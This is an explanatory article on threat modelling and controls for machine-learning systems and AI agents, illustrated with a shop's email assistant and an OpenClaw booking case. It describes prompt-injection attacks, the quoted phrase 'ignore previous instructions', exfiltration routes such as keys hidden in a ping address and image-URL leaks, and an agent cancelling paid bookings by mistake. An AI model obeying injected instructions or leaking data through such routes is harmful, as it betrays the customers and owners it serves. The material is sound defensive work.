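# Threat modelling and technical controls in securing machine-learning systems

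## What are threat modelling and technical controls?

Threat modelling is the practice of describing a system, finding what can go wrong with it, deciding what to do about those problems, and checking the result. Technical controls are the safeguards that engineers build into or around a system, such as filters, permissions and alarms. Both come from ordinary computer security and now also apply to machine-learning systems, whose behaviour comes from training on data instead of from rules that a programmer wrote.

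Suppose a shop uses an AI assistant to answer customer emails. The assistant is a language model, a program that produces text by predicting one fragment of a word (a token) after another. It reads the emails, can query the database of customers' names, addresses and orders, and writes the replies. Engineers call a language model with tools like these an AI agent, because it can act as well as produce text.

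### The basic terms

A *threat* is a possible event that would harm the system or the people who depend on it. For example, someone might send an email that gets the assistant to reply with another customer's address. A threat can also arise without an attacker, as when the assistant confuses two customers with the same name and sends one of them the other's order history. The *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* (2012), which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) wrote for federal agencies, lists human error, equipment failure and natural disaster as sources of threats alongside hostile attack.

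A *vulnerability* is a weakness that lets a threat succeed. The shop has one if the assistant's database account can open every customer's record, even though the assistant needs only the record of the person who wrote in.

*Likelihood* is the probability that a threat succeeds against a given system in a stated period. Some organisations express it as a number and others as a grade such as "low". NIST splits the estimate into the chance that somebody tries and the chance that the attempt then does harm. For an attack, the first depends on the attacker's intent, capability and choice of targets. Suppose the shop estimates a 50% chance that a malicious email arrives in the next year, and a 10% chance that the assistant gives data away when it does. The likelihood is then 5% for the year. Over five years at the same rate it is about 23%, so the estimate has to include the period.

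*Impact* is the size of the harm if the threat succeeds, say $400,000 in compensation and lost business. *Risk* combines likelihood and impact. When both are numbers, multiplying them gives the *expected loss*, here $20,000 a year.

A *technical control* changes one or both of those quantities. The shop could filter incoming mail, or set off an alarm when the assistant opens more than a few records for one email. It could also limit each query to the record that matches the sender's address. This last control applies *least privilege*, the rule of giving a person, program or agent only the access its task needs. The risk that remains after controls are in place is the *residual risk*. According to NIST, most vulnerabilities trace back to a control that is missing or weak. New vulnerabilities also appear when the business or its attackers change but the controls stay the same.

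### The four questions

In *What is threat modeling?*, part of the Threat Modeling Manifesto, fifteen practitioners define the activity as "analyzing representations of a system to highlight concerns about security and privacy characteristics". The representation is usually a drawing. Most of the work follows four questions from Adam Shostack, a security engineer who was in charge of threat modelling methods at Microsoft in 2008 and now trains companies in them. *Understanding the Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (Shostack, 2024) gives the questions in their current form, and the shop might answer them as follows.

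1. *What are we working on?* The team draws the customers, the inbox, the assistant and the database, with arrows for the data that flows between them. It then marks the trust boundaries, the points where data or commands pass between parts that the shop trusts to different degrees. One lies between the customers' emails and the assistant, another between the assistant and the database.
2. *What can go wrong?* The team looks for threats along the arrows, above all where they cross a boundary. Methodical aids exist, such as the STRIDE list of threat categories and the branching diagrams that engineers call attack trees, but a team can start without them.
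3. *What are we going to do about it?* Shostack allows four responses: mitigate the risk, eliminate it, accept it or transfer it. The shop could mitigate by narrowing the assistant's database access. It could eliminate this particular risk by taking the database away from the assistant and having staff look up orders, or transfer part of the cost to an insurer.
4. *Did we do a good job?* This began as a mechanical check that the team had a diagram, had found some threats and had filed them as bugs. Shostack later widened it to ask whether the work was effective and efficient, and whether the people who did it would do it again.

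Only some answers to the third question are technical controls. Shostack avoids the wording "How are we going to fix that?" because the right response may be a redesign or a decision to leave something out. His example is a sign-up process that collects pictures of identity documents. If nobody uses the pictures again, they aren't worth the burden of protecting them, and the sensible response is to stop collecting them.

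The questions took years to reach this form. By 1999, Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg had described a threat modelling method in an internal Microsoft document. Shostack's *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft* lists the four steps of the company's process in 2008 as diagramming, threat enumeration, mitigation and validation. When a reviewer asked for evidence that these were the right approaches, Shostack replied that he claimed only that they were useful. He turned the steps into questions in his 2014 book *Threat Modeling: Designing for Security*. The first question in its introduction, reproduced in Packt's *How To Use This Book*, is "What are you building?" and the last is "Did you do a decent job of analysis?"

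In later wording, "we" replaced "you", which sounded like an outside consultant, and "working on" replaced "building", which suggested that a team had to analyse the entire product, including finished parts that are expensive to alter. The Manifesto, which Shostack co-wrote, followed in 2020, and Tufts University describes his four questions as its foundation. It includes the question of whether the team did a "good enough" job, a phrase that Shostack finds helpful for beginners but hard to assess over the long run. The Manifesto also lists "finding and fixing design issues over checkbox compliance" among its values.

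The framework is still used for teaching. Yun (2026), in *Threat Modeling Intensive with Complete AI*, describes a course at that year's Black Hat security conference from the point of view of a developer at Shostack's company. Drawing the system felt familiar to Yun, and the third question led Yun to consider the organisation behind the software. Security engineers may find a threat and a remedy, but a manager may still put the remedy on the backlog because a release is due.

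### Two meanings of "threat model"

Security engineers and machine-learning researchers use "threat model" to mean different things, which causes confusion. In a machine-learning paper it usually means the *attacker assumptions*, which are what the researchers assume an attacker wants, knows and can do. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye et al., 2019) explains how to state them. For example, researchers studying a program that labels pictures might assume that the attacker wants the program to give any wrong label, has complete knowledge of the model ("white-box" access), and may change a picture $x$ into $x'$ only if $D(x,x') \le \epsilon$. Here $D$ measures how different the two pictures are and $\epsilon$ is a small limit, for instance on how far any single pixel may change.

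With those assumptions fixed, robustness has an exact meaning. One common measure is

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{x':\,D(x,x')\le\epsilon} L\big(f(x'),y\big)\Big]$$

where $f$ is the model, $y$ the correct label and $L$ a score for how wrong the model's output is. For each picture, one finds the permitted change that does the most damage, and then averages that damage over all pictures.

This precision makes a claim about a defence falsifiable and settles what counts as breaking the defence. If researchers claim that a defence withstands changes up to a certain size by one measure of distance, an attack that uses a different measure may be valuable research, but Carlini and colleagues wouldn't call it a break. *SoK* (2026), a paper on attackers who collude in machine-learning pipelines, formalises the assumptions as a tuple of seven sets that cover the attacker's objectives, capabilities,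 knowledge and access.

None of this shows that the assumed attacker resembles any real one. *Adversarial Examples on Object Recognition* (2020), a survey, warns that such a threat model defines a hypothetical attacker who may have no bearing on real attackers. Carlini and colleagues concede this about the assumption that an attacker can make only tiny changes to a picture. They defend the assumption as a minimum test, because a machine-learning model that fails against such a limited attacker will almost certainly fail against one with more freedom.

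Security engineers use the term more broadly, for the analysis of a whole deployed system that the four questions produce. Evtimov, Cui and colleagues had full access to deployed machine-learning systems with millions of users. In *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020), they report that vulnerabilities often lay in the ordinary code that combined the outputs of several models, and that making each model more accurate did not remove them. Most of the research literature studies one model in isolation, which misses flaws of this kind. People who run such systems already seem to take the broader view. *Mental Models of Adversarial Machine Learning* (2021), an interview study, found that many practitioners described workflows with several models, or the entire surrounding system, when researchers asked them about security.

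For the shop, one attacker assumption is that an outsider can send the model any text but cannot see its internals. A threat model in the engineers' sense would include that assumption, along with which records the database account can open, what harm a leaked record would cause, and who checks the alarm at weekends.

### Four kinds of attack

Four attacks on machine learning come up repeatedly, and all of them appear in the taxonomy that NIST (2025) published to standardise the field's terms.

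*Evasion* means altering an input so that a trained model misclassifies it. A well-known demonstration made a vision system read stop signs as speed-limit signs. Evasion can also be as simple as a fraudster rewording a scam until the shop's spam filter lets it through.

*Poisoning* happens earlier, during training. The attacker tampers with the training data to change how the model behaves. If the shop retrains its assistant on past correspondence, anyone who writes to the shop contributes to that data.

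*Model extraction* means copying a model's function by querying it many times and learning from the answers. The attacker may need no more access than any customer has. The original model still works correctly, so the harm is to confidentiality.

*Prompt injection* is text that makes a language model follow an attacker's instructions. It is indirect when the attacker hides the text in material that the model reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a job applicant whose CV contains hidden text telling the model to approve it for interview. The shop's assistant is exposed to the same attack because it reads email from strangers.

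### Why prompt injection is hard to remove

The name comes from an older attack, SQL injection, in which a visitor types a fragment of a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can reliably prevent this with parameterised queries, which send the command and the visitor's text to the database separately, so the database never treats the text as a command.

A language model has no equivalent. It receives the shop's instructions and the customer's email as a single sequence of tokens, and predicts the next token from all of them. David C concludes that prompt injection may never have a complete fix, as SQL injection does. Developers can put markers around the email to label it as data. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes such labels as useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. Persistent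 attackers have repeatedly bypassed them, according to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, the University of California San Diego and other institutions.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, try to turn this experience into a theorem. A language model first converts each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. The word "write" gets the same embedding whether it stands in the shop's instructions or in a customer's email. Now imagine the best possible detector, one that looks at the model's internal numbers and guesses whether they came from a trusted or an untrusted source. If both sources are equally common, its error rate is

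$$P_e^{*} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(1 - \mathrm{TV})$$

where TV, the total variation distance, is 0 when the two sources produce identical distributions of numbers and 1 when they never overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the detector is wrong 5% of the time. It is never wrong only if there is no overlap at all.

The distributions certainly overlap for single tokens, because shops and customers use the same words. But a working model combines each token with its neighbours, and Pant and colleagues assume, rather than prove, that the distributions of the resulting internal states overlap too. The theorem depends on that assumption, which is plausible given the record of broken defences. Even if the assumption holds, the theorem rules out only a perfect guarantee inside the model, not defences that work most of the time. It also doesn't cover systems in which a program outside the model decides which actions to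 allow.

Much of the practical advice starts from that gap. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends treating the model as an untrusted component, much as an operating system treats the programs it runs. David C passes on a rule from an online discussion: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. While handling a stranger's email, the shop's assistant could then open only what that stranger is entitled to see. The injection might still succeed, but the attacker would get only information they were already entitled to, such as their own order history.

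### A safeguard and the reasons for it

A control is a safeguard, and people need a threat model to work out whom it works against, what route an attack would take, and whether the safeguard is enough.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* analyses a real attack that shows the difference. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had a sensible control that required a person to approve many of the commands that could send data to unknown places on the internet. But `ping`, which tests whether another computer is reachable, ran without approval. An instruction hidden in a code file could make the agent read secret keys and then ping an address with the keys written into it. Looking up that address sent the keys to the attacker's server. The product would have passed a check for an approval step, but to find the gap, someone had to start from the secret keys and work out how they could leave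 the machine.

The shop could make the same mistake with its rule that the assistant may open only the record matching the sender's address. Whether this rule suffices depends on the attacker. It is a good control against a stranger who writes under their own name, but it does very little against someone who forges a customer's address unless the shop also verifies senders.

Threat modelling and controls therefore do different jobs, and one can't replace the other. A threat model is an analysis, so it doesn't block any email itself. Controls do block things, but the shop can't tell just from having them, even if they come from a standard list, whether they block the things that matter. Each new control is also a reason to repeat the analysis, because an attacker may respond by waiting, bringing more resources, changing method or picking a less protected target, which NIST calls threat shifting.

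## How is a threat model of an AI system built?

A team usually builds a threat model in eight steps. It lists the assets it wants to protect, draws how data moves through the system, marks the trust boundaries, decides which attackers are credible, lists the threats, arranges the serious ones into attack trees, rates them, and chooses controls.

Methods differ mainly in where they start. *Threat Modeling* (Hernan, Lambert and colleagues, 2006) describes a Microsoft approach in which engineers draw a diagram of the system and then examine every component for every kind of threat. *MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) starts from the most serious harms to a business and works backwards to the attacks that could cause them. A team that goes component by component is less likely to overlook a part of the system, but it ends up with a long list of threats, many of which hardly matter.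 Working back from harms keeps the list short, but leaves out any harm the team didn't think of.

### Assets, data flows and trust boundaries

An asset is anything whose theft, alteration or absence would cause harm. The shop with the email assistant would list its customer records, its database password and the assistant itself. Machine learning adds assets that ordinary software doesn't have, and some are easy to miss. In *Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, Mauri and Damiani (2022) examine how each of these could fail, using failure mode and effects analysis. One of their examples is validation data, which engineers use to judge a model while it is still training. Training often stops when the error on this data rises, so an attacker who alters a single validation item may be able to cut training short without touching the training data.

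The next step is to draw a data flow diagram. Rectangles stand for people and services outside the system, circles for running programs, pairs of parallel lines for stored data, arrows for data in motion and dotted lines for trust boundaries. Hernan, Shostack and colleagues give rules for checking the diagram. Data can't come from nowhere or vanish, so every store needs a writer and a reader. Data also can't move by itself, so a program has to move it between a person and a store.

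The shop's first drawing breaks both rules. It shows customers, an inbox, the assistant and a database, but no mail server to deliver messages and nothing that writes orders to the database. The orders come from the shop's website, where customers can also leave a note for the courier. Once the website is on the drawing, the team can follow that note into the database and on to the assistant, which may read it weeks later while answering an email. If the note contains instructions, it is an indirect prompt injection that reaches the assistant without passing through the inbox. *Prompt Infiltration via Public-Facing Application*, an entry in the catalogue of attacks on AI kept by the US research organisation MITRE, covers planted text of this kind, which can remain in a system for a long time and affect several users and tools.

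Trust boundaries are the most subjective part of the drawing. In Microsoft's machine-learning guidance, *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019) tell teams to assume that an attacker has already compromised both the training data and its supplier. They give the example of a company that trains a model on oil-futures data from a well-known website. If someone breaks into the website and alters the figures, the company trains its model on false data even though nobody has touched its own computers. The guidance has long lists of review questions for finding such cases, including how the team would know if its data had been poisoned and whether it could go back to an earlier version of the model.

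In *Threat Modeling Thursday* (2020), on the Shostack + Friends Blog, Shostack wondered why Microsoft presented this as a new way of viewing trust boundaries, since a complete diagram would already include the training data with a boundary around it. He also worried that so many review questions would make threat modelling look like an inspection just before release, when a team should start while the design can still change. Both points are fair, but the reminder is still useful because training may have finished months before anyone draws the running system, so a team can easily leave it out.

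### Choosing the attackers

Van hamme and colleagues keep an attacker in the analysis only if that attacker has a credible motive and a workable route to the system. This saves a lot of work, since a small business doesn't have to consider every intelligence service. Hernan and colleagues are more cautious about judging motives, and think a team that can't imagine why anybody would want its data should still assume that somebody wants it.

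The two pieces of advice conflict less than they seem to, because a team can see routes of attack on its own diagram but can only guess at motives. Dropping an attacker who has no way in is therefore safer than dropping one who seems to have no motive. Van hamme and colleagues also hold that the list should include accidents as well as attackers for any system in which a model acts on its own.

### Listing threats with STRIDE

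Many teams use STRIDE to find out what can go wrong. It is a set of six threat categories, named for their initials, that Kohnfelder and Garg devised at Microsoft. Threats in each category violate one property that a secure system should have.

| Category | Property it violates | Example with the shop's assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | A stranger forges a customer's address, and the assistant treats the stranger as that customer |
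| Tampering | Integrity | Someone sends misleading emails so that the assistant learns from them when the shop retrains it |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation | A customer has the assistant cancel an order and later denies it, and no log links the cancellation to the email |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | The assistant puts one customer's address in a reply to another |
| Denial of service | Availability | Thousands of very long emails use up the month's budget for the model |
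| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | A stranger's email gets the assistant to change prices, which only staff may do |

The categories that apply depend on the part of the diagram. Hernan and colleagues check data flows and data stores for tampering, information disclosure and denial of service, outside parties for spoofing and repudiation, and programs for all six categories. Suppose the shop's corrected drawing has one outside party (the customers), three programs (mail server, assistant and website), one database and eight flows. The team has $2 + 3 \times 6 + 3 + 8 \times 3 = 47$ questions to answer. Hernan and colleagues suggest looking harder at a flow that crosses the internet than at one that stays inside a trust boundary, but they would still check the latter, because people sometimes draw the boundary in the wrong place.

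One event can fall under several of the categories. Deleting a salesperson's computer from a list of approved machines, for example, tampers with the list and also denies service to the salesperson. Hernan and colleagues call it tampering, but advise readers not to worry much about the label as long as they write the threat down.

They also admit that a team can't prove a system secure in this way. Components that are safe on their own may become unsafe when connected, often because the connection breaks an assumption that one of them relied on. The machine-learning flaws that Evtimov's team found in the code between models were of this sort.

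### Adapting the method to machine learning

STRIDE predates most of the attacks that machine-learning engineers now worry about, and experts disagree somewhat about how well it covers them. Shostack wrote on the Shostack + Friends Blog that he wouldn't expect analysts to discover evasion attacks with STRIDE unless they had special training. An analyst who reads "tampering" thinks of someone altering a file, and may not think of an imperceptible change to a picture.

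Mauri and Damiani's STRIDE-AI keeps STRIDE's six threat categories but redefines the security properties that those threats violate. For example, a model is *available* if it computes useful outputs that are clearly distinguishable from random noise. An attacker who adds random samples to the training data until the model learns nothing has therefore carried out a denial of service, even though the model still answers every query promptly.

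Their definition of *confidentiality* for training data is more exact. Let $F$ be the model trained on the training set $f$, and let $F'$ be a model trained on the same set with one record $e$ replaced by a random record $r$. The training set is confidential if, for every record $e$, an observer of $F$ can infer no more about $e$ than an observer of $F'$ can. Some models fail this test by construction. For example, a nearest-neighbour classifier labels each new item by looking up the most similar training example, so anyone who receives the model also receives the training set.

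Mauri and Damiani tried the method on a system that predicts equipment failures at solar power plants. They split tampering with the training data into two routes, adding false records and changing the labels on genuine ones. Devices at the plants sign each record cryptographically, so the analyst could rule out the first route. But the company attached the labels later, on its own platform, and the signatures didn't cover them. An inspector with a list of controls would have found the signatures in place and might well have missed the unprotected labels.

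The last step, ranking the threats, was less informative. Mauri and Damiani used DREAD, an older scheme in which an analyst scores each threat from 1 to 10 on damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then averages the scores. Spoofing the training data scored 4.0, tampering with it 4.4 and tampering with the model 5.2, and all three got the label "medium risk". Mauri and Damiani note that DREAD can give inconsistent results because the scores are subjective, and they use it only for a quick first assessment.

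Marshall and colleagues instead listed the attacks on machine learning directly. For most of them, they give mitigations, a severity and a parallel from traditional security, so that security engineers can use the list without first becoming data scientists. They compare poisoning aimed at particular predictions to an intruder's persistent access to a network, and rate it critical. They compare poisoning that only ruins the data to a denial of service, and give it the lower rating of "important". They treat targeted evasion as similar to elevation of privilege, reasoning that the attacker now controls the model, whereas Shostack would classify it as tampering.

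A list of attacks without a system diagram makes it hard to notice what each attack requires. Shostack illustrated this with a companion Microsoft document, which describes an attacker who adds noise to an X-ray image so that a model reads a healthy scan as abnormal. The document states that the attack needs no special privileges. Shostack sketched the system and disagreed, because the attacker would still need permission to write the altered image back to the hospital's image store.

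Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, proposed MAESTRO, which is meant for AI agents and especially for systems with several of them. An analyst divides the system into seven layers:

1. foundation models
2. data operations
3. agent frameworks (the software for building agents)
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and observability
6. security and compliance
7. the agent ecosystem, where agents meet users and one another

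Huang lists typical threats for each layer, and the analyst then looks for attacks that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the computers that run an agent (layer 4) and plants false data in the agent's data store (layer 2), which corrupts the model at its next update (layer 1). The next steps are rating the threats, planning mitigations, and monitoring.

MAESTRO covers some threats that don't fit naturally into STRIDE, such as agents that collude, or an agent whose goals drift from what its owner intended. Mauri and Damiani fit data poisoning under tampering without difficulty, so Huang goes too far in arguing that STRIDE lacks the scope for it. Shostack makes the better objection that the tampering category won't bring the attack to mind. Huang's longer lists help with that, but they have gaps. None of the seven lists includes prompt injection by name. It appears only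 later in the article, as a threat to conversational agents that have few constraints. Huang gives no case in which a team used MAESTRO and found threats that it would otherwise have missed.

### Catalogues of known techniques

Instead of thinking up every attack themselves, analysts can consult ATLAS, MITRE's public catalogue of attacks on AI systems. Its entries are divided into tactics and techniques. A *tactic* is something the attacker wants to achieve at some stage of an attack, such as keeping a foothold in the system. A *technique* is a way of achieving it. Most of the tactics also exist in ordinary computer security. According to CyberDefenders' *MITRE ATLAS*, a glossary entry from a training company, two are particular to AI: gaining access to a model, and preparing the attack, for instance by building a substitute model to practise on.

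The MITRE ATLAS catalogue grows quickly. MITRE's *Updates* (2025) counted 66 techniques in September 2025, and CyberDefenders counted roughly 101 in the May 2026 release. If a team based its threat model on the September list and never revised it, the model would lack about a third of the techniques in the May release. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that MITRE has moved to monthly releases.

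ATLAS also grades each technique by the evidence that it works. A technique is "feasible" if researchers have shown it to work in an academic setting. The higher grades are "demonstrated" and then "realized", which is for techniques seen in real attacks. MITRE (2026) proposes this maturity grade as a proxy for real-world likelihood. The grade is sensible for sorting a long list, but a technique that worked once against another system may still be unlikely to work against the shop's.

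MITRE investigated OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant that can run commands, read files, browse the web and send messages on its owner's computer. It examined four cases from January and February 2026. In one, a researcher found hundreds of OpenClaw control panels open to the internet. In another, researchers published a harmless demonstration of a poisoned add-on and exploited flaws in the add-on registry to make it look trustworthy. The add-on reached more than 4,000 downloads within an hour. As a result of the investigation, MITRE added seven techniques to ATLAS. It matched most of the techniques it observed with mitigations, such as requiring a person to approve an agent's actions. For three techniques, including one in which an attacker switches off the agent's safety settings, MITRE lists no mitigation and reports only that it is still investigating.

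OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, offers a much shorter list. In August, OWASP (2026) released the current edition of its Top 10 for applications built on language models and cross-referenced it to ATLAS. SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* lists prompt injection first, followed by disclosure of sensitive information and "excessive agency", meaning that a model has more power to act than its task needs. It then lists risks from suppliers, poisoning of data or models, unlimited use of resources, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in embeddings, and unsafe handling of the model's output.

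The shop's team can learn from a catalogue that prompt injection exists, but to find where it could happen in their own system, they have to go back to the diagram and look for the places where outsiders' text reaches the model. That text arrives in the emails, their attachments and the courier notes.

### From a harm to an attack tree

An attack tree, which the security writer Bruce Schneier described in 1999, puts the harm at the top and the ways of causing it below. Some branches are alternatives, while others must all succeed together. MATRA, a method from Van hamme and colleagues, uses trees with four levels: the harm, the objectives an attacker must achieve to cause it, the techniques for each objective, and the routes by which each technique could work in the system being modelled. The techniques come from catalogues such as ATLAS and OWASP's lists, and the routes come from the data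 flow diagram.

Their worked case is a developer who runs an online booking platform alone and uses OpenClaw for help. The developer gives the assistant instructions through Telegram, a messaging app. The assistant also reads and answers customers' support emails, and it can query the live database that holds every customer's details, bookings and invoices. It runs without a sandbox, which is OpenClaw's default setting. (A sandbox is a sealed-off environment that limits what a program can reach.)

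Van hamme and colleagues identify seven assets and rate how bad a loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability would be for each one, as low, moderate or high. A high rating means major disruption or loss from which recovery is slow or impossible. They identify nine harms this way and rate eight of them high. They keep a malicious customer, a competitor and an opportunistic outsider as attackers, and add accidents as a fourth source of threats.

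They look most closely at a malicious customer who wants other customers' records. This attacker has little technical skill but does have legitimate access, since anyone with a booking can write to support. The customer sends an email with instructions hidden in an attachment, and the assistant looks up other people's records and passes them on. To succeed, the attacker must both steer the model and get the data out, and MITRE ATLAS has an entry for each step. *Exfiltration via AI Agent Tool Invocation* covers the second step, in which an agent sends out data through a tool it is allowed to use, as part of what looks like a normal action.

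### Scoring the tree

The analyst first grades every route at the bottom of the tree in two stages. In the first stage, the analyst compares the attacker's capability with the skill the route requires to get the *capability fit*.

| Attacker's capability | Low skill needed | Moderate skill needed | High skill needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | High | High |
| Moderate | High | High | Moderate |
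| Low | High | Moderate | Low |

The analyst then judges how likely the route is to succeed against the controls already in place, and combines this with the capability fit to get the route's likelihood.

| Capability fit | Low chance of success | Moderate chance of success | High chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Moderate | High | High |
| Moderate | Low | Moderate | High |
| Low | Low | Low | Moderate |

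Next, the grades move up the tree. An attacker will take the easiest route to an objective, so each objective gets the highest likelihood among its routes. The harm occurs only if every objective succeeds, so the harm gets the lowest likelihood among its objectives. In symbols,

$$L_{\text{harm}} = \min_{o}\;\max_{v \in o} L(v)$$

where $o$ runs over the objectives and $v$ over the routes to each objective. Likelihood and impact together give the risk, a number from 1 to 9 that comes from multiplying the two grades with low as 1, moderate as 2 and high as 3.

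| Likelihood | Low impact | Moderate impact | High impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 3 (moderate) | 6 (high) | 9 (very high) |
| Moderate | 2 (low) | 4 (moderate) | 6 (high) |
| Low | 1 (very low) | 2 (low) | 3 (moderate) |

In the default setup, steering the model and getting data out both have a high likelihood, so the lower of the two is also high. The impact is high as well, which gives a risk of 9.

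Running the assistant's commands in a sandbox without network access stops them from sending data to an outside server. The risk stays at 9, though, because the score is the highest grade among the routes, which hasn't changed. OpenClaw's email and messaging tools run outside the sandbox, so the assistant can still email the records to someone. It can also put them into the address of an image in its Telegram reply. The app then fetches the image automatically, which sends the data to whoever runs the image's server.

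To lower the risk, the developer must also deal with the remaining ways data can get out. Van hamme and colleagues add two controls, restricting outgoing email to approved recipients and removing or rewriting links in the assistant's replies that could carry data. They then grade every way out as low, and the risk falls to 3. The likelihood of an attacker steering the model is still high because the assistant has to read customers' emails to do its job. Since the attacker must achieve both objectives, the developer can lower the risk by making only one of them unlikely, provided they close every route to it.

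The risk score of 3 depends on some debatable judgements. In the combination table, a route with a high capability fit never drops below moderate likelihood, however good the control. The customer's capability is low, so the routes out can be graded low only if each of them takes at least moderate skill. If even one took little skill, the likelihood could fall only to moderate and the risk only to 6.

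The list of approved recipients is a bigger worry, because the assistant answers customers and the attacker is a customer. If customers' addresses are on the list, the assistant can send the records to the attacker in an ordinary reply. The developer could prevent this by limiting what the assistant may look up while it handles an outsider's message, which is the rule David C passes on. Van hamme and colleagues don't discuss this problem, but their tree makes it easy to find, because somebody can add "email to the attacker's own address" as a route and grade it.

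### A harm without an attacker

Van hamme and colleagues apply the same method to an accident. The developer asks the assistant to cancel all unpaid bookings older than 90 days. The assistant writes a valid database command but omits the condition that the bookings be unpaid, so it cancels the paid ones too. Customers receive cancellation notices, the payment system attempts refunds, and the revenue report is wrong.

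Two things must again happen together: the model makes a mistake, and the mistake takes effect. Capability fit does not apply because there is no attacker. The analyst instead grades how often the event would occur by itself, and the final grade cannot be higher than that. The mistaken command gets a grade of moderate. No control makes the mistake less likely, which would raise the grade to high in an attack, but here it stays at moderate. Hernan and colleagues give a reason for treating accidents and attacks differently. A flaw that chance would trigger once in a billion times may hardly matter in ordinary use, but an attacker can deliberately create the conditions that trigger it.

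The likelihood of the second event, the mistake taking effect, is graded high by default because the assistant is allowed to change anything in the database. The overall likelihood is therefore moderate, and the risk is 6. If the developer gives the assistant a read-only database account, the overall likelihood falls to low and the risk to 3.

| Harm | Source | Setup | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
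|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer records leak | Malicious customer | Default | High | High | 9 |
| | | Sandbox without network | High | High | 9 |
| | | Sandbox, approved recipients, cleaned links | Low | High | 3 |
| Booking platform stops | Competitor | Default | High | High | 9 |
| | | Limits on database queries | Low | High | 3 |
| Bookings corrupted | Accident | Default | Moderate | High | 6 |
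| | | Read-only database account | Low | High | 3 |

With a read-only account, the assistant can no longer cancel any bookings, even those the developer wanted cancelled. The score leaves out this drawback. Van hamme and colleagues mention an alternative that keeps the function, in which the assistant prepares the change and a person confirms it before it becomes permanent.

The impact grade in the accident case is also debatable. The table of business impacts grades accidental damage to the database as moderate and only deliberate damage as high, but the scenario is graded high because MATRA rates each harm at the worst level that any source could cause. If the impact were graded moderate, the control would reduce the risk from 4 to 2 instead of from 6 to 3, and a developer might rank this harm differently against others.

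The table also lists an outage of the booking platform, which involves the same database as the other two harms but needs a different remedy. A competitor plants an instruction on a web page that leads the assistant to run a query so heavy that the platform stops working. Limits on each query's running time and resource use would prevent this. A read-only account wouldn't, because the query only reads data. The network sandbox helps with neither database problem, since the assistant needs access to the database to do its job.

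### Limits of the scores

Van hamme and colleagues based these grades on expert judgement and the documented features of OpenClaw, and they don't report testing the attack routes on a running copy. They defend the coarse three-step scale as a way to limit subjectivity, and point out that anyone can inspect and dispute the grade at each node. Results from simulated attacks or logs of real systems could improve the grades.

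The tree can contain only what the analyst knows about or the catalogues list. But when someone discovers a new technique, the team can see which objective it serves and re-score only the harms above that objective.

The scoring rule can also understate the risk when an attacker has several moderately likely routes, because it takes only the highest likelihood. If three independent ways to get data out each work 30% of the time, an attacker who tries all three succeeds with a probability of $1 - 0.7^3$, or about 66%, but the rule gives 30%. Van hamme and colleagues recognise this and recommend also reviewing the full set of workable routes. Taking the lowest likelihood across objectives can instead overstate the risk. If two independent objectives each succeed 50% of the time, both succeed only 25% of the time, but the rule gives 50%.

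Van hamme and colleagues have so far applied MATRA only to a single agent. The method may need to be extended for systems in which agents pass messages to one another, because an injection that succeeds against one agent can spread to the next.

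## What do input validation, output monitoring and access management stop?

The shop can put controls at three points around its assistant. Input validation checks material before it reaches the model. Output monitoring checks the replies and tool commands the model produces. Access management determines which of the assistant's requests the database and other tools will carry out. Each control relies on assumptions about the attacker or the system and fails in a fairly predictable way when they are false.

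### Input validation

The simplest input validation compares data with a fixed description of what it should look like. If the shop's website has a field for a delivery date, a few lines of code can reject everything except real calendar dates within the next year, leaving about 365 possible values. An attacker can still enter the wrong day, but not a database command. An equally simple check rejects emails above a certain length, which prevents anyone from running up the bill for the model with a few enormous messages. Stopping thousands of short ones would need a separate limit.

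Input validation checks take very little computation, and they work when harmful inputs differ from harmless ones in form. They don't stop harmful inputs that have the correct form, such as an order number that has the right number of digits but belongs to somebody else.

The text of a customer's email can't be checked like this. Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, attribute the difference to SQL's strict grammar, which makes parameterised queries possible and which ordinary English lacks. Customers' emails are also full of legitimate instructions. "Please send the invoice to my accountant" can be an honest request from one person and attempted theft from another. The difference depends on who wrote it and what that person is entitled to, neither of which is visible in the text.

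Removing every instruction that comes from outside would break useful work. *ToolFence* (Li, Cao and Xiao, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to log in to a website. The site emails a one-time code and tells the agent to type it into a confirmation page. The agent has to follow that instruction to log in, although it comes from a third party. Blocking known bad phrases such as "ignore previous instructions" disrupts less useful work, but David C warns against relying on it because an attacker can reword the same request in endless ways.

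A classifier, a second model trained on examples to tell injected instructions from ordinary text, can catch rewordings that a list of phrases would miss. It scores each email, and the shop blocks those above a threshold. It relies on new attacks resembling its training examples, and an attacker who can keep trying will look for ones that don't. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues found in *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) that most of the published defences against prompt injection and similar attacks failed against attackers who adapt. The researchers still consider classifiers worth having because they are easy to install and stop some unsophisticated attacks. A stricter threshold would stop more attacks but also block more legitimate email, because many successful injections read like routine office messages.

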